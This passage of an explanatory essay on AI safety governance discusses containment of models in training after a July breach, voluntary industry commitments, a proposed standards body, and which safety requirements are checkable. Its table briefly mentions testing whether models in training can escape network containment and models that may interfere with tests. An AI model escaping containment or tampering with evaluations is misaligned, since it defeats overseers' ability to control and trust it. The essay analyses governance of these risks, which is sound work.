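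But until a rule binds everyone, each company has a reason to do less. Anterola and colleagues expect that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, its rivals will face pressure to match it. Anthropic's largest revision of its framework, in February 2026, is consistent with this. Zhu reports that the company explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally.

The July incident led OpenAI to accept some large burdens anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now requires safety cases, which the DO-178C committee considered and left out. These measures are hard to explain if companies do only what is easy. However, they bind only OpenAI, which can relax them, and a rival that avoids the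 overhead can do more training with the same computers.

Other companies have yet to write the lessons of July into a common technical requirement. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, so its competitors can study what went wrong. The White House accord calls for audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but it does not specify how to contain a model during training.

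In November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to allow some independent testing, to shut down systems that go wrong, and to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is right, but a promise to develop common standards at least gives a committee a starting point.

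Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also create a committee of their own. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they first wanted federal oversight and are now planning a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. That would be an important difference from FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, and from SC-167, where companies had to negotiate with the regulators who would later judge their software. The three developers could write a standard quickly, but none of them would have a strong reason to object if it was too easy to meet.

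### Whether to start before anyone knows how to verify safety

People who want AI safety researchers to work on technical standards argue that standards spread good practice from the best companies to the rest and give regulators something to cite. They also think a standard could limit what AI agents can do on the internet, or give countries a basis for monitoring an international agreement. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) say in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They think frontier developers could likewise contribute expertise and resources that governments lack.

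Sceptics reply that standards have little influence on the leading companies, which build the most dangerous systems. A developer might need to go well beyond any standard to be safe, and the paperwork could slow careful companies and let a careless one get ahead. Aviation and nuclear power are also imperfect examples of voluntary action, because regulators in both industries can refuse permission to operate. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to regulators, so they do not treat industry initiatives as a complete substitute for regulation.

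The deeper objection is that nobody knows how to verify that a very capable system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Defenders of standards have a good answer to part of this. A committee that cannot agree on any way to show that a type of system is safe can write a standard that no such system can meet. On this view, technologies that everyone knows are wildly unpredictable are the easiest cases for a committee. The draft aviation standard similarly excludes learned components from Levels A and B.

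That answer works best when a product that does not meet the standard cannot be sold. An aircraft manufacturer cannot simply install an excluded component and sell the aircraft. A frontier developer can ignore a voluntary standard and release its model, and even under the EU's AI Act it could try to show compliance in another way. The answer also depends on the experts being able to recognise a dangerous system. This is much harder when a frontier model behaves well in every test and only some experts trust it than when everybody considers it unsafe.

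A committee that started now would therefore find some requirements much easier to write than others:

| Possible requirement | How an outsider could check it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| List every change to a safety framework | Compare the two versions | Only the companies' willingness |
| Keep models in training off the internet | Inspect the network and attempt to escape | Cost and rivalry; repeating the test for each new model |
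| Add safeguards once a model completes a set cyberattack | Run the same test | Agreeing on the test and replacing it often |
| Keep the added risk of biological attacks below a set limit | No reliable way yet | Missing evidence, some of it dangerous to collect |
| Keep harmful behaviour below a set rate across all uses | No known way | The technology: unlimited uses, deliberate misuse, and models that may interfere with tests |

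Keeping models in training off the internet comes closest to a demanding requirement in the sense of DO-178B. It is specific and checkable, and it takes substantial work. OpenAI restructured its systems to achieve it only after July, so it probably goes beyond what developers normally did before then. MC/DC may have started similarly, as a practice at one or two leading companies before a committee required it of everyone. But containment protects people only from a model in training, and committees cannot write a comparable requirement for everything a released model might do until researchers find a way to test it.
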